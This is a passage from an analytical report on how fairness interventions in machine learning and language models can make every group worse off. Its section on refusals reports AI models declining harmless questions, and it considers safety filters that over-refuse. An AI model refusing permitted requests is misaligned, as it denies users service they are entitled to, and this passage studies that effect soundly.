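Many fairness methods were designed for tabular data, such as census records and credit files. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two free toolkits on such data, using the toolkits' own example code. With Fairlearn, they trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They raised the tree's maximum depth from four to ten so that it could treat men and women differently.

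Three runs of the code each used a different target: equal rates of positive predictions, equal recall, and an equal share of lower earners correctly identified. In every run, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. Men were the advantaged group for the first two targets and women for the last. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit gave a similar result on German Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers are good risks. Women gained and men lost.

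The German Credit result is weak evidence by itself. The dataset has only 1,000 rows, and *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that the relation between fairness and accuracy was more erratic there than on three larger datasets. But *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger test of eight methods on 44 tasks built from five datasets, including Adult and German Credit. Depending on the method, recall rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. The methods that improved fairness most also tended to harm the advantaged group most.

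These are trades, but Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the usual reports can't show whether the advantaged group's losses helped the disadvantaged group. In an additional experiment that helps answer this, Chen and colleagues applied the best of the methods only to the disadvantaged groups and left decisions about everyone else unchanged. The disadvantaged groups still gained, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method applied to everyone. The overall share of favorable decisions rose by only 0.01 on average. The losses to advantaged groups were therefore largely unnecessary in these tasks.

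Chen and colleagues count a favorable decision as a benefit, which is reasonable for a loan the borrower can repay. But a borrower who defaults may be worse off than one the lender turned down.

On tabular data, however, giving up overall accuracy does not always raise the worst-group score. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census data for four tasks, including predicting income and employment. One method set a separate cutoff for each group to equalize both false positives and false negatives. It lowered both overall accuracy and the worst-group score among groups defined by race and sex by 13.3 points.

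Part of that loss reflects how common each outcome is, since a classifier can be accurate by predicting the more common one. When Tomar gave the two outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served group. Tomar also checked whether the losses were concentrated in some group, and found no more concentration than random differences between training runs would produce. The losses probably occur because each group's data allow only certain combinations of the two error rates. To match the group that is hardest to predict, the method has to make the classifier worse for the others.

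*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), by contrast, cites earlier work as showing that developers can equalize error rates with a negligible loss of accuracy. That may be possible on some data, but it was rare on Tomar's. When separate cutoffs narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline's in only 1.7% of cases.

Leveling down can happen in deployed systems too. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system for evening out who sees certain ads raised advertisers' costs, so the ads reached fewer people.

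### Comparison with a well-tuned baseline

A fairness method can look good because the ordinary model it is compared with is poor. Tan and colleagues therefore searched for the best settings of every method, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. The search took more than 10,000 hours on A100 chips. Four of the datasets show faces or people, and two show skin conditions. In the seventh, Waterbirds, the classifier must identify a kind of bird, and the image background defines the groups.

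Their main table compares ordinary training with 13 alternatives. One alternative could not handle one of the datasets, which leaves 90 comparisons on test data:

| Result compared with ordinary training | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups gained | 29 | 32% |
| Worse-served group gained, better-served group lost | 9 | 10% |
| Both groups lost | 39 | 43% |
| Better-served group gained, worse-served group lost | 13 | 14% |

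General degradation was thus about four times as common as a trade. These figures favor the fairness methods, because Tan and colleagues chose the version of each one that did least harm on a separate validation set. Many differences were also too small to be reliable. Methods fell into the same category on the validation and test sets in only 49 of the 90 cases. DFR, which retrains the last layer of a network, appeared to help both groups on all seven datasets during validation, but on only two in the final test.

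Random data augmentation, which was not designed to make classifiers fairer, accounted for seven of the 29 cases in which both groups gained. The developer makes random changes to the training photographs, such as rotating them or altering their colors, to add variety. Tan and colleagues describe it as consistently improving parity without a loss of accuracy, but in their results the gap in group scores narrowed on only two datasets, from 4.31 points to 3.78 on Facet and from 2.92 to 2.51 on Fitz17k, a set of skin images. It widened on the other five. The case for augmentation is that it helped nearly everyone, since the worst-group score rose on six datasets and stayed the same on the seventh.

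In the FairFace experiment, the classifier predicted ethnicity and the groups were men and women. The results show how this improvement would fare under a cap. The CelebA experiment, in which the task was to recognize wavy hair, shows the effect of penalizing the gap.

| Dataset and method | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ordinary training | 66.34 | 67.21 | 0.87 |
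| FairFace, group DRO | 65.22 | 65.82 | 0.60 |
| FairFace, augmentation | 67.69 | 69.13 | 1.44 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 83.76 | 90.52 | 6.76 |
| CelebA, penalty on the gap | 83.17 | 89.07 | 5.90 |

On FairFace, the ordinary model and the group DRO model would pass a one-point disparity cap, while the augmented model, which dominates both, would fail. Group maximin would rank the augmented model first. On CelebA, the penalty narrowed the gap by making both groups worse off. Across the seven datasets, the penalty helped one group and hurt the other in two cases, and made both worse off in five.

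The benefit of augmentation fits the variance explanation. In a separate comparison by Zietlow and colleagues, random augmentation raised the worst-group score on CelebA from 89.15% to 90.17%. Adding their synthetic faces raised it only to 90.33%, so most of the gain came from the simpler, standard technique.

Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy and fairness both depended on the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network during training), the learning rate and whether the network was pretrained. Network depth mattered less. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from Waterbirds, where many methods improved both accuracy and fairness, because correcting for a misleading background may be easier than correcting for differences between groups of people.

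### Models that take images and text

Tan and colleagues gave the same kinds of tasks to general models that accept images and text, without training them further. The table shows averages over five of the datasets for the smallest and largest Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma models and for two sizes of Llama 3.2. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | Worst-group score | Gap |
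|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 68.16 | 66.10 | 3.89 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 70.79 | 66.86 | 7.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.36 | 75.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 78.39 | 76.31 | 3.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.33 | 61.58 | 10.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.84 | 74.40 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 74.54 | 69.32 | 10.08 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.03 | 70.51 | 11.09 |

In all four families the larger model had the higher worst-group score, but in three of them it also had the wider gap. Under a five-point cap on these averages, the small LLaVA would pass and the large one would fail. Worst-group scores did not always rise steadily between these sizes, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored lower than the smallest one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores themselves are out of date.

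General models did not reliably beat classifiers trained for the task. On UTKFace, where the task was to identify gender and the groups were defined by race, Gemma 3 27B scored 96.89% for its worst-served group with a gap of 0.85 points, while the ordinary specialized classifier scored 91.78% with a gap of 2.26 points. On CelebA, the specialized classifier beat every general model in Tan and colleagues' main comparison.

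They also tested a fairness method called SFID on CLIP, an older model that matches images with descriptions. SFID narrowed the gap between groups on CelebA from 15.97 points to 13.69, but this was again general degradation because both groups' scores fell. The worse-served group went from 67.43% to 66.36%, and the better-served group from 83.40% to 80.05%.

### Penalties can make simple models inefficient too

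The same problem occurs in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, so memorized training data can't explain every such loss. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, used logistic regression to predict employment from American census data, with men and women as the groups. They added a penalty for unfairness and varied its weight. In all three data samples, the resulting models moved well away from the efficient frontier, meaning that other settings of the same classifier would have given both men and women a lower loss.

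Tanji and colleagues show this in graphs but don't report how large the avoidable losses were. They based their penalty on individual fairness, which concerns how a model treats similar people, rather than on the gap between the groups' losses. But a penalty on that gap can also reward leveling down, as the mean minus λD example showed.

Their alternative, BADR, stays on the frontier by minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' losses, much as Martinez and colleagues do. An outer procedure adjusts only the weights, searching for the efficient model that is least unfair by whatever measure the developer has chosen. (This nesting of one optimization inside another is what "bilevel" means.) Tanji and colleagues compared it with four other ways of choosing the weights on 102 datasets:

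| How the groups were weighted | Test accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.28% | 0.295 |
| Equally | 76.37% | 0.343 |
| In inverse proportion to their size | 76.34% | 0.347 |
| By minimax training | 76.33% | 0.337 |
| All weight on one group | 75.85% | 0.318 |

BADR reduced unfairness by 14% compared with equal weights and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. In 40 runs that predicted quantities such as students' grades, it reduced unfairness by 21% while the typical error rose by 2%. The comparison doesn't include the penalized models, so it doesn't measure how much better BADR is than a penalty. But efficient models with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in fairness, so a developer may be able to improve fairness with little loss of accuracy and without accepting a dominated model.

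### When the tradeoff is real

A tradeoff between accuracy and parity is real when no available model could improve parity without making some group worse off. One cause is a difference in base rates, or how common an outcome is in each group. In Thomsen's hospital, half the tumors in one group were malignant and a fifth in the other. Suppose the hospital must give positive results to the same share p of each group, with p between 20% and 50%. Even software that recognizes every tumor perfectly would then have error rates of at least 50 − p points in the first group and p − 20 in the second, which add up to at least 30 points. With p at 35%, each group loses 15 points of accuracy. When the target is equal rates of positive results, a model can therefore do worse on every group without having been poorly trained.

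Different base rates don't force the same choice on a developer who wants equal accuracy, since a perfect classifier has no accuracy gap. Equal accuracy can even conflict with equal rates of positive predictions. On CelebA, Tan and colleagues tested MCDP, which penalizes differences between groups in the rate of positive predictions. It raised the score for equality of those rates from 67 to 93 out of 100, but the worst-group score fell from 83.76% to 77.13% and the accuracy gap widened from 6.76 points to 7.52. In the experiments in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), methods that reduced one measure of unfairness also tended to increase another and to lower accuracy.

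A model's limited capacity can also create a real tradeoff between groups. Suppose a lender must use a single income cutoff, and reliable borrowers in one group tend to earn less than those in the other. Any cutoff that suits one group will misjudge many people in the other. A model that considers more facts about each applicant might serve both groups better, so the tradeoff lasts only while the lender must use a single cutoff.

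Scarce data have a similar effect, because they limit how well any model can serve a group. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied the house-value estimates that American counties use to set property taxes. When assessors know little about each house, their estimates tend to cluster around the local average, so owners of cheap houses pay too much tax and owners of expensive ones too little. Smith and colleagues built their own valuation models from records of 26 million sales. Adding facts about the properties usually made the models more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

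Fairness in that study refers to how the tax burden is split between cheap and expensive houses, so the result doesn't prove that every group's score rose. But it suggests that developers far from the frontier may not yet face a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. In a 2019 survey of assessors' offices, only 16% used statistical models of this kind, which leaves a lot of room for improvement before any office has to choose between the two.

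An apparent tradeoff is more likely to reflect poor training when the developer did not tune the ordinary model, measured errors only on training data, or added a penalty without checking whether another model dominates the result. If the aim is equal accuracy and both groups lose accuracy on new cases, the developer can return to the ordinary model and look for another way to help the worse-served group.

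### How far these results apply to language models

The explanation based on memorized data applies only partly to language models. Developers train these models mainly on huge collections of text, much of it used only a few times, and many sentences could continue in several acceptable ways. Training error therefore stays well above zero, so a constraint applied to the training data could still affect the gap on new text. Image classifiers are a better guide to later training on a small set of examples, which a large model can memorize.

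The tabular results apply most directly to language models used as classifiers, for instance to sort job applications. Chen and colleagues report that Maheshwari and others had earlier found losses for the best-served groups and no gains for the worst-served in image and language classification with several personal attributes at once. The trade-offs that Fairlearn produced on census records are a poor guide to open-ended tasks, such as explaining a tax form in Amharic.

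Augmentation may be harder to transfer to text. A rotated photograph of a face is still a valid photograph and is easy to make. There is no equally simple way to turn English text into good Amharic text, and a developer who relies on machine translation may pass on the errors of a system that is weak in Amharic.

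## What happens in language models

Researchers usually publish multilingual models' scores for each language, so languages are the easiest groups for seeing how the two rules would treat real language models. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests models with 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions about local topics, such as a singer little known outside Sweden. An answer is correct only if it matches a reference answer word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

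### Small gaps in weak models

For each model, Hupkes and Bogoychev report the average score and the gap between the best and worst languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o all averaged about 34%, but their gaps were 34.8, 39.2 and 48.8 points. Only Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, with a gap of 8.0 points and an average of 2.5%, would pass a ten-point cap on the gap. The other ten models had gaps of at least 28 points.

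Scores can't fall below zero, so a model's gap can't exceed its highest score, and a model that fails in every language has a small gap. A model with a low average can still have a large gap, as the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B did, with an average of 10.1% and a gap of 39.2 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore recommend reading the gap together with the average.

These models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, averages 94.0% on GMMLU, so it can score 70% or less in at most eight of the 42 languages.

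Uppadhyay and colleagues tested more recent models, but only ones whose weights anyone can download. They sorted languages into five tiers by how much data and how many language tools each has. The table shows each model's average score by tier, in percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest tiers.

| Model | Fewest resources | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Most resources | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
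| Qwen3.5 122B | 51.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.1 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 73.5 | 37.4 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 47.3 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 33.5 |
| Tiny Aya | 28.8 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 37.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 22.1 |
| Sarvam 105B | 51.4 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 74.7 | 23.3 |
| Sarvam 30B | 24.4 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 44.8 | 20.4 |

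Sarvam 30B had the smallest gap of the seven models and also the lowest score in every tier. Sarvam 105B, from the same developer, scored at least 24 points higher in every tier but had a slightly wider gap. A 22-point cap on the gap in these averages would pass only Sarvam 30B. Qwen3.5 122B, by contrast, had a narrower gap than the smaller Qwen3.5 4B, because it scored 15 points higher in the lowest tier and seven points higher in the top one.

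Group maximin ranks Sarvam 30B last, as it should. But it ranks Sarvam 105B first, because that model's score in the lowest tier is 0.1 points above Qwen3.5 122B's. Qwen scored 2.0 to 17.6 points higher in the other four tiers.

Not every benchmark covers every language, so part of the difference in scores between tiers could come from differences between the benchmarks. To check this, Uppadhyay and colleagues put scores on a common scale within each benchmark. The average across models still rose from each tier to the next.

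Standard indices of inequality have the same weakness as D. On tests of knowledge and understanding, Sarvam 30B had the third-lowest Gini coefficient of the seven models, so its scores were among the most equal relative to their average. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a uniformly weak model and a uniformly strong one both show perfect parity under most such indices.

### Why the gap depends on the test

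A developer can also shrink the gap without changing the model, by choosing a different test. Hupkes and Bogoychev split their questions into an easier half, about frequently visited Wikipedia pages, and a harder half, about less visited ones. Across all the models, the average score was 24% on the easier half, with an average gap of 37 points, and 21% on the harder half, with an average gap of 34 points.

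The source of the questions mattered even more. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced local questions with translations of English ones, GPT-4o's score in some languages changed by as much as 22 points. Local questions are closer to what speakers might ask, but they may not be equally hard in every language. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, and they suspect that its question writers asked easier questions. Some of the gap between languages on local questions may therefore come from differences in how hard the questions are.

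Gaps also vary with the skill a test measures. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compares ordinary tests, which have a fixed list of questions, with "functional" tests. One functional test generates mathematics problems from templates by changing the names and numbers. Another gives the model instructions that software can check, such as how to begin or end an answer.

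Cohere markets Aya Expanse 32B for its multilingual ability. The gap between its English, French and Spanish scores averaged 5.9 points on the fixed tests but was 25.9 points on following instructions. Under a ten-point cap, the model would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

The fixed tests measured knowledge, reading and mathematics, which are different skills from following instructions, so this result does not show that they had underestimated the gap. In mathematics, where the comparison is closer, Qwen3-8B's gap between the same three languages was smaller on the functional test (8.6 points) than on the fixed one (14.4 points). When Ojewale and colleagues added languages with fewer resources, the instruction test also tended to show smaller gaps than a fixed reading test did.

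Evaluators often have one language model judge another's open-ended answers, and the judging itself can create a gap. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven such judges, including GPT-5.1, pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The judges chose correctly most often in European languages and least often in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges favored the English one.

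Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's answers are better than a rival's on a share p of questions, and the judge identifies the better answer with probability q in every case. The measured win rate is then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a model's true win rate is 80% in both English and Yoruba, but the judge is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in Yoruba, the measured win rates are 74% and 56%. The measured gap is 18 points even though the model performs equally well in both languages. A developer who closed that gap by making the English answers worse would have to lower the true English win rate from 80% to 57.5%.

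Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, try to separate the model's contribution to a score from those of the test and the language. They describe the score of model m in language ℓ on task t as

s = μ + α_ℓ + β_t + u_m + ε,

where μ is a general average, α_ℓ is the effect of the language, β_t is the effect of the task, u_m is the effect of the model, and ε is whatever remains. The sum μ + α_ℓ + β_t is the score that a typical model would get in that language on that task, and they call it the performance potential. Dividing a model's actual score by this potential gives its performance realization ratio. A ratio of 1.2 means that the model scored 20% above what is typical. They measure a model's disparity by how much its ratios vary relative to their average.

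Adjusting scores for the task corrects some obvious errors. In one collection of 11 datasets, Haitian Creole appeared only in an easy one, so its average score put it among the ten best-served languages. After Hu and colleagues made the adjustment, it ranked 34th. They also found that two older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, performed worse than GPT-4 but more evenly across languages. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones performed better and more evenly.

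The weakness of the ratio is that each language's potential is based on the models in the sample. If every developer neglects Amharic, its potential is low, and a poor score can have a ratio of 1 even though a developer may be able to do much better with more effort.

Using the ratio in a disparity cap could even hurt the worst-served group. Suppose a typical model scores 75 in English, 64 in Hindi and 40 in Amharic. Model A scores 90, 80 and 60, so its ratios to the typical model are 1.2, 1.25 and 1.5. Because its ratio is highest in Amharic, the quickest way to make the ratios more equal is to lower its Amharic score from 60 to 48. Hu and colleagues propose the ratio for measuring disparities, not for deciding which models to release, and they report its average as well as its variation.

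### Moving data and capacity between languages

A developer who has to close a gap and can't easily raise the lowest score can lower the highest in several ways. The evidence on these methods comes from experiments and comparisons between models. It doesn't include a documented case of a developer making a released model worse to meet a group criterion.

One option is to train the model on less English text and more Amharic text. The developer would intend to trade some English performance for better Amharic performance, but the result is leveling down if the added Amharic text is too repetitive or too badly translated to improve the model's Amharic.

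Uppadhyay and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the mixture of training data matters. They estimated how well each model should do in each language from features such as the language's script, its resources and how finely the model splits its words. Some combinations of model and language still did about five points better or worse than expected, which the researchers attribute mainly to developers' undisclosed choices about training data. They did not train models on different mixtures, so their results can't show how many points a developer would lose in English for each point gained in Amharic.

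The same analysis suggests a way to help other languages without lowering English. The best single predictor of a model's score in a language was how similarly it represented the same sentences internally in that language and in English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. Developers can train a model to represent translations more similarly, but the link to scores is again a correlation, and only an experiment could show whether such training would raise them.

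### Tuning to the worst-served group's preferences

Groups can also differ in what they want from a model. Developers usually adjust a language model to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

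A single reward model trained on everyone's choices averages their preferences. Suppose that 80% of the choices come from a majority that prefers the first of two answers nine times out of ten, and 20% come from a minority that prefers it two times out of ten. The reward model learns that people choose the first answer 76% of the time, which is roughly right for the majority but wrong for the minority.

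*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that some loss to such a group is unavoidable with a single reward model. The minimum loss is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, so it is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes minorities' poor service to averaging preferences, and recommends preserving differences in preferences when training the reward model.

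In an experiment with simulated users, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

*MaxMin-RLHF* instead sorts users into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then repeatedly adjusts the language model to suit whichever group currently has the lowest reward. This makes group maximin the training goal, much as in group DRO. The table compares this method with ordinary RLHF for one pair of groups. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, favored the tuned model over the original.

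| Training method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.9 | 52.6 | 3.2 |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 2 to 1 | 55.6 | 48.9 | 6.7 |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 6 to 1 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 11.4 |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 11.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.8 | 55.6 | 2.2 |

Compared with the six-to-one model, the minority gained 8.9 points and the majority lost 0.3. Compared with the ten-to-one model, both groups gained. The results were similar for two other pairs of groups when compared with a model trained on a two-to-one mixture. In one pair, the minority gained 16.0 points and the majority lost 0.3. In the other, the minority gained 4.3 and the majority lost 1.1. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a point or less mean very little.

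These results show no sign of leveling down, but they may exaggerate the benefit of maximin. The users who supplied choices for the separate reward models appear to have come equally from the two groups, so the first row of the table is the fairest comparison. The minority gains three points in that comparison, and most of its larger gains over the other rows could come from having more of its members in the data.

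How much the majority loses also depends on whether one answer can satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive movie reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and the tuned model produced reviews that were both positive and short. If the majority had wanted long reviews, no single length would have satisfied both groups, and maximin would have tended to leave them equally dissatisfied, as minimax training often does.

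Maximin training could also cause losses that help nobody if the developer doesn't put the groups' rewards on a common scale. People's choices between answers reveal only the difference between the answers' rewards. If a developer added ten to every reward in one group's model, the model would predict the same choices, but that group might no longer have the lowest reward. Training may then keep favoring a group that is already well served.

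*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, and minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. It also adds information about the user's group to the prompt, so the model can learn to give long reviews to one group and short ones to the other. This removes much of the conflict between them. The appendix describes a compromise between this worst-group objective and the ordinary average, which would protect better-served groups more.

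### Refusing to answer

Refusals can easily equalize scores. If model A declined a third of English questions and a quarter of Hindi ones at random, its scores would go from 90, 80 and 60 to 60 in every language. This is pure leveling down, and the model would pass any disparity cap. It could happen by accident if a developer trained a safety filter mostly on English examples and the filter rejected too many harmless English questions.

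MultiLoKo gives some evidence of how refusals affect real gaps. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested four models both before and after their developers had trained them to act as chat assistants:

| Model | Average before | Average after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 | 21.7 | 28.8 | 42.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 39.2 |
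| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7 | 2.5 | 28.4 | 8.0 |

All four averages fell, and Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute this partly to unnecessary refusals and failures to follow the required format. But the gap narrowed for only two of the models, and for Llama 3.1 70B it widened by almost 14 points. A developer therefore can't count on refusals to reduce a gap unless they mainly affect the best-served languages or, as with Qwen, the model gets nearly every question wrong.

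Qwen's figures give a rough estimate of how far the score in its best language fell as the gap narrowed. Before chat training, it scored at least 28.4% in that language. Afterwards, its average was 2.5% and its gap was eight points, so it can't have scored more than 10.5% in any language. Its score in the language that had been its best therefore fell by at least 17 points.

The comparison is imperfect because the earlier versions saw five worked examples before each question and the chat versions saw none, so some chat models may have known the answer but phrased it differently from the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the English questions because Hupkes and Bogoychev could not get it to answer in a form that their software could read. A person might have judged many of those answers correct. Low scores of this kind are evidence of lost service only if the answers themselves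 got worse.

### Shorter and vaguer explanations

A model can give some people less even when it answers everyone. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain decisions about hiring, medical care, credit and legal risk. Each of the 80 scenarios came in two versions with the same decision, which differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these.

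The two explanations differed in length by 29.9 words on average. Some of this difference is expected, because almost any change to a prompt slightly changes a model's answer. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much. The direction of the difference is more informative. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians.

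Veldanda measured disparity as an absolute difference,

Δ = |m(A) − m(B)|,

where m(A) and m(B) are the lengths of the two explanations, or their values on some other measure. This has the same weakness as D. A developer can remove the difference between men and women by adding 17 words to the explanations for men or by cutting 17 from those for women, and Δ is zero either way. Cutting would be leveling down only if the extra words were useful. The longer explanations for women did contain more distinct reasons, which suggests that at least some of them were.

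Veldanda then tried two instructions on the two models with the largest disparities. One was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average difference in the number of distinct reasons fell from 4.2 to about 3.2 with either instruction. This is an absolute difference, so it could have fallen because the thinner explanations gained reasons or because the fuller ones lost them.

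The largest improvement is also the hardest to interpret. Veldanda had each model justify the opposite decision as well and measured how much its explanation changed. An explanation that would fit either decision is probably too vague to help the person who receives it. Both instructions reduced the difference between groups on this measure by 78% to 95%. But as Veldanda notes, the difference would shrink whether the explanations became equally specific or equally generic for everyone. People would have to read them to find out which had happened.

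Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, measured how much a model's answers differ when different groups ask the same question in their own styles. They had one model rewrite questions in the supposed styles of Black and white men and women, and another model answer them. On an income-prediction task, the second model's accuracy ranged from 60% for the style of Black women to 75% for that of Black men. Taking the most common answer to several rewordings of each question made the answers more similar across groups, and the largest difference on their measure fell from 0.16 to about 0.09.

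Answers can become more similar without becoming better, since the difference would also be zero if the model gave everyone the same wrong answer. The majority vote probably removes some errors that depend on incidental wording, but showing that the worst-served group benefited would require comparing its accuracy before and after the vote.

### Mentioning groups less often

A model can also avoid treating groups unequally by saying less about them. If it writes "he" more often than "she" when describing a doctor, a developer can make the two words equally likely or make the model use neither. The second approach may remove a stereotype but also leave out something the user needed to know.

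Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, ran an experiment that could distinguish these approaches. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The test questions described two people, such as a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a cab, and asked which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. The description settled the answer in half of the questions, and in the rest the correct answer was that nobody could tell.

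For the unsettled questions, the bias score is the number of answers that follow the stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the total number of answers. A model that always replied "can't be determined" would have a perfect score of zero, but it would be wrong whenever the description did identify the person, which is why the other half of the test is needed.

Saito and colleagues trained a model called LLaDA on its own answers and added a penalty for assigning different probabilities to comparable words for groups. They then measured the total probability of these words and how unevenly the model divided it among them, from 0 for an even division to 1 when a single word got everything. In their example, two words have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Changing both to 0.04 makes the division even and keeps the total at 0.08. Reducing them to 0.0015 and 0.0005 makes the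 words rare but leaves the division as uneven as before.

| Version of LLaDA | Unevenness | Total probability, per thousand | Bias score | Correct when unsettled | Correct when settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.886 | 1.13 | 0.123 | 70.3% | 94.2% |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.888 | 1.52 | 0.072 | 77.1% | 93.7% |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.674 | 0.64 | 0.024 | 92.5% | 93.5% |

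With the penalty, the model divided probability more evenly and used the words less, with their total probability falling 43% from the original model's level. Because the division became more even, Saito and colleagues conclude that omission alone probably does not explain the lower bias score. They measured this only on the words the penalty covered, so the model may still treat other words for the same groups unevenly.

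The drop in total probability is a little surprising, because the penalty does not directly discourage the words. It depends on the ratio between their probabilities, which stays the same if both are halved. One likely explanation is that the model more often concluded that nobody could tell who was meant, and so discussed either person less. That conclusion was right on the unsettled questions. On the settled ones, accuracy was only 0.7 points below the original model's, a difference too small to be reliable, so the model had not simply learned to avoid naming anyone.

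This is good evidence that a developer can reduce stereotyping without much harmful omission, at least on short questions with three possible answers. It is weaker evidence about longer writing. A model could pass this test and still write a medical summary that fails to mention that a disease is more common among women, because none of the test's questions require that kind of information.

The training also caused losses that the bias score did not measure. When Saito and colleagues trained two other models on the models' own answers, both became worse at grade-school mathematics, with or without a fairness penalty. These losses were avoidable, because a simpler method, which trained the models only on the correct final answers, caused no reliable loss in mathematics for any of the three models.

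The bias score also depended on the settings the models used to generate answers, such as how many words they filled in at each step. Across 24 combinations of these settings, every model's score varied by more than 40%, and the models' ranking often changed. A developer could therefore improve a model's measured fairness by choosing favorable settings for the test, even if users later ran the model with different ones.

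In an early trial, Saito and colleagues weighted the penalty three times as heavily as in their final version. The model's answers shrank from about 1,100 tokens to 330, and it stopped giving a final answer in the required form. Their scoring method excludes answers without a readable final choice, so a model that gives no readable choice on most questions can still get a good bias score on the rest. Saito and colleagues noticed the problem because they also recorded how often the model failed to answer.

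## How the definition of groups changes the verdict

A developer can also change how fair a model looks by choosing which groups to report. For example, English speakers can count as one group or as dozens. Splitting a group can never raise the worst-group score or narrow the gap between groups.

To see why, suppose an evaluator divides group G, with n_G test items, into k subgroups with n_1, n_2, …, n_k items. The score for G is an average of the subgroup scores, weighted by size:

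s_G = (n_1/n_G)s_1 + (n_2/n_G)s_2 + … + (n_k/n_G)s_k.

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it or higher than the highest, so

min over j of s_j ≤ s_G ≤ max over j of s_j.

Splitting G into subgroups never raises W or narrows D. If G had the lowest score of all the groups, at least one of its subgroups scores as low or lower, and if G had the highest, at least one scores as high or higher. Merging groups never lowers W or widens D.

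At one extreme, an evaluator puts everyone in a single group. D is then zero for every model, and every model passes any cap. At the other, each test item is its own group and scores either 0 or 100, so W is 0 and D is 100 for any model that gets one item right and another wrong. Between these extremes, whoever draws the partition can often decide which models pass. (The proof covers only splitting and merging. Replacing languages with age groups could move W and D in either direction.)

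### A dialect inside English

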